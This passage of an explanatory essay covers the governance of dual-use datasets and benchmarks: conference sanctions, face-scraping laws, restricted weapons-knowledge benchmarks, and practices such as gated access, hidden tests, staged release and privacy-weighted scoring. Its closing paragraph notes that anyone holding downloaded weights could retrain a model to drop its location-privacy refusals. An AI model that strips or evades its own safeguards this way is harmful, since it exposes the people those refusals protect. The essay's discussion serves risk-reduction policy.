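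NeurIPS reversed the policy four days later and apologised, saying it had meant to apply only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* describes the organisers' attempts to calm the dispute. The broader ban would have kept the listed companies' researchers from presenting papers, but the companies could still have downloaded the conference's public datasets.

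US export controls also generally exclude published technology and software. In October 2019 the United States put Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and Yitu on its Entity List, which limits what can be exported to them. An organiser may need a licence to send one of these companies a private dataset, but the company can usually download a public one without anyone's permission.

### Laws on collecting faces

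Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or security footage. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban would cover a tool that gathers every face it finds online so that customers can search for strangers. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a project like MS-Celeb-1M, whose creators started from a list of names and could argue that their scraping was targeted.

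The Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A university could therefore scrape faces for a benchmark with a tool it had built only for research, although it would still have to follow European privacy law. A company that later downloaded the photos would not have scraped anything itself. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

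Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue violators themselves and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million Flickr photos with facial measurements, which it had created to make face recognition fairer. Two Illinois residents whose photos were in the dataset sued IBM and several companies that had obtained it, including Microsoft and Amazon.

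A federal judge in Seattle ruled in favour of Microsoft and Amazon in October 2022 because the conduct at issue had not taken place mainly in Illinois. The Illinois law can still be expensive for anyone who distributes a face dataset, and it gives the people pictured a right that most licences do not. But it does not apply to state and local government agencies, including the police. It may also discourage researchers from building the varied test sets they need to find errors in commercial software.

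### Benchmarks on biological and chemical weapons

Researchers who test AI models for dangerous knowledge have had to consider release more carefully, because a good question about making a weapon could help someone make one. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety and its partners published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber threats. They wrote questions about knowledge related to the most dangerous steps, and removed the most sensitive items before release. A model that does badly on these questions probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too.

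This method is harder to apply to surveillance, where one photo of a stranger does little to improve a tracking system but a million labelled photos can do a lot. The nearest equivalent is to remove the most useful detail from the whole set. A geolocation benchmark could publish the city where each photo was taken but keep the exact coordinates on a private server. Researchers could still compare how well methods identify cities, but developers would have no labels for training a model to find a street.

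The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its partners announced in 2025, is more restricted. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The developers published these results and shared the questions with AI companies for testing, but did not post the full set online.

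An organiser could run a geolocation test in the same way. Only a few companies make the strongest general AI models, so sending a private test to each would be practical. This approach would be less suitable for face recognition, where dozens of vendors compete. A private test would also be hard to publish in the NeurIPS dataset track, which requires the public part of a dataset to be the main contribution.

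### Seven proposed practices

The table shows which part of a contest each practice could limit, its main cost and who would enforce it.

| Practice | What it could limit | Main cost | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before data collection | Data | Delays | University ethics boards and funders |
| Lifelong stewardship | Later use of data and weights | Years of extra work | Dataset creators and conferences |
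| Gated access | Data, code and weights | Fewer users and outside critics | Whoever holds the files |
| Hidden test servers | Test data | Running and securing the server | The organiser |
| Staged release | Early access to data, code and weights | Slower research | Dataset creators |
| Screening of entrants | Scores, credentials and prize money | Unfair exclusions | The organiser or platform |
| Scores that reward privacy | The task | Disagreement over how to weigh privacy | The organiser, through the ranking |

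### Review and stewardship

University ethics boards review a study before data is collected, early enough to prevent a bad dataset, whereas conference reviewers see a dataset only after it exists. But the boards mainly protect the people taking part in the study. Under US federal rules, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the research among its risks. A board can ask whether students agreed to appear in a video without asking whether a tracking method developed on that video will help to arrest someone else. Boards also have to check what happens after approval, as Duke's case showed when the filming broke the approved terms.

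Much face recognition research needs no ethics board review. *FunFace* (2026), which describes a way to train systems for poor-quality images, states that it was exempt because it collected no new data. The researchers promised not to distribute withdrawn datasets, but they also promised to release their trained models and listed that release among their measures to reduce misuse. Releasing the models helps outsiders check the results, but it also lets vendors use the improvement immediately. Funders could require a separate review of likely uses, including for projects that rely on existing data.

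Stewardship means looking after a dataset for as long as people use it. Peng and colleagues want creators, conferences, users and the wider research community to share this responsibility. They compare withdrawn datasets with retracted papers, which researchers also continue to cite. Clear notices would help in both cases, as would conference checks on whether authors are relying on withdrawn work. Peng and colleagues also recommend that licences state what users may do with models trained on the data, a common source of confusion.

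*Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (2025) shows how a benchmark's creators might try to limit misuse after release. The benchmark tests methods for finding a particular object from a picture and a written description. Its creators recognised that someone could adapt these methods to faces or number plates, or follow a person by looking for a rare handbag. They promised to test for such risks periodically, provide a form for reporting misuse, and revoke access for people who break the rules. These commitments are sensible, but revoking access does not delete copies people have already downloaded, and the team will need time and money to keep its promises.

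Stewards also have to decide what to preserve. Peng and colleagues point out that critics cannot study a dataset that has disappeared, even if systems trained on it are still in use. An archive open only to auditors would be better than deleting every official copy, and it would fit the exception in the NeurIPS code.

### Gated access and hidden tests

*MultiGait* (2026), a benchmark for recognising people and their characteristics from the way they walk, has fairly strict access rules. Every user must sign an agreement and wait for approval. They may use the data only for academic research, may not modify it, and should send the administrators a copy of any publication that uses it. The ban on modification, if researchers obey it, will prevent a repeat of what happened with Duke's videos, where an edited version outlasted the original. The administrators will also have a list of users to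 contact if they withdraw the data.

An academic-only rule can let in military and corporate researchers, since military academies do academic research and SenseTime has run a joint laboratory with a university. Administrators therefore need to check who applicants work with as well as where they work. The rule could also keep out a journalist investigating the dataset. An independent appeals panel would reduce this problem but add to the cost.

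*How Private is Private?* releases lists of files without the images, which avoids publishing another copy of people's faces. The lists are useful only to someone who already has the original datasets. But the organisers of one of those datasets, MegaFace, have withdrawn it, so a researcher who wants to use the full benchmark has a reason to keep or look for an old copy.

Hidden tests such as NIST's protect the photos better, but vendors still get feedback and a ranking they can advertise. Hiding the test data also has little effect if the organiser publishes a large training set. KaliBench's training examples, for instance, improved the small model, and a private test would not have prevented that. For surveillance tasks, organisers would do better to publish a small sample and keep most of the labelled data private.

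### Staged release and screening

In a staged release, creators publish the least risky parts first and the rest later if the early results are reassuring. The Stanford group stopped partway when it published PIGEON's code but withheld the weights. A benchmark's creators could first publish scores and a small sample, then use a pre-release uplift test to decide whether to publish the full dataset. Staging gives creators time to notice a problem, but they cannot take back what people have already downloaded.

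NeurIPS gives authors little time to delay releasing a dataset. In 2026, they had to submit by 6 May and received acceptance decisions on 24 September, and the deadline for publishing their data was soon after. A surveillance use might take years to appear. Conferences could allow longer delays for high-risk datasets if reviewers had access from the start and authors committed to a date for the next decision on release.

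Screening entrants could make a contest less useful to surveillance vendors, which seem to gain more from credentials than from data. A good screen would cover a company's customers as well as its nationality. If IARPA had asked about customers in 2017, it could have learned that NtechLab claimed to have police users, though it might not have objected.

A rule based on entrants' customers would be fairer to individual researchers than one based on citizenship, but harder to enforce, because companies can hide their contracts or enter through a university partner. Organisers could at least require winners to disclose their owners and government customers, and withdraw a title if the disclosure was false.

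### Scores that reward privacy

Changing how a benchmark is scored affects what researchers try to build. *Emergent AI Surveillance* tested safeguards for image search software that was meant to find objects but had learned to recognise people. The most effective safeguard detects people in the images and leaves them out of the search index. On one video dataset, this cut accuracy (mean average precision) on searches for people to 4.4% and preserved 89.0% of performance on other searches. Training the model to mix up different people was less effective. It cut accuracy on people to 10.6% and lowered performance on other searches by 7.1 percentage points.

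An organiser could reward such safeguards with a simple score:

score = object accuracy − λ × person accuracy

Here λ sets how heavily an entry is penalised for recognising people. Suppose one system scores 80% on objects and 60% on people, while another scores 72% and 5%. With λ = 0, the first system wins by 80 to 72. With λ = 0.5, the second wins by 69.5 to 50. Choosing λ is a judgement about privacy, so organisers should publish it before the contest and explain their choice.

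Other benchmarks directly measure how well tools protect privacy. *Not Where You Think* (2026) describes 525 ordinary outdoor photos for testing tools that hide where a photo was taken. Eight members of the research group took some of the photos and agreed to their use. *How Private is Private?* measures how well software removes identity from face images. The paper acknowledges that the scores could also help people evade lawful face recognition, but considers the added risk modest because the methods and recognition systems are already public.

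Many geolocation benchmarks discourage refusals, because a model that refuses to locate a photo scores no better than one that gets it completely wrong. Qian and colleagues suggest teaching models when to decline requests for precise locations. A benchmark could support this by giving credit for refusing to locate someone's home and for correctly identifying a famous monument. A company that runs a model could maintain these refusals, but a user who can download the weights could train the model to stop refusing. Such scoring would therefore protect people best when combined with limits on access to the model.
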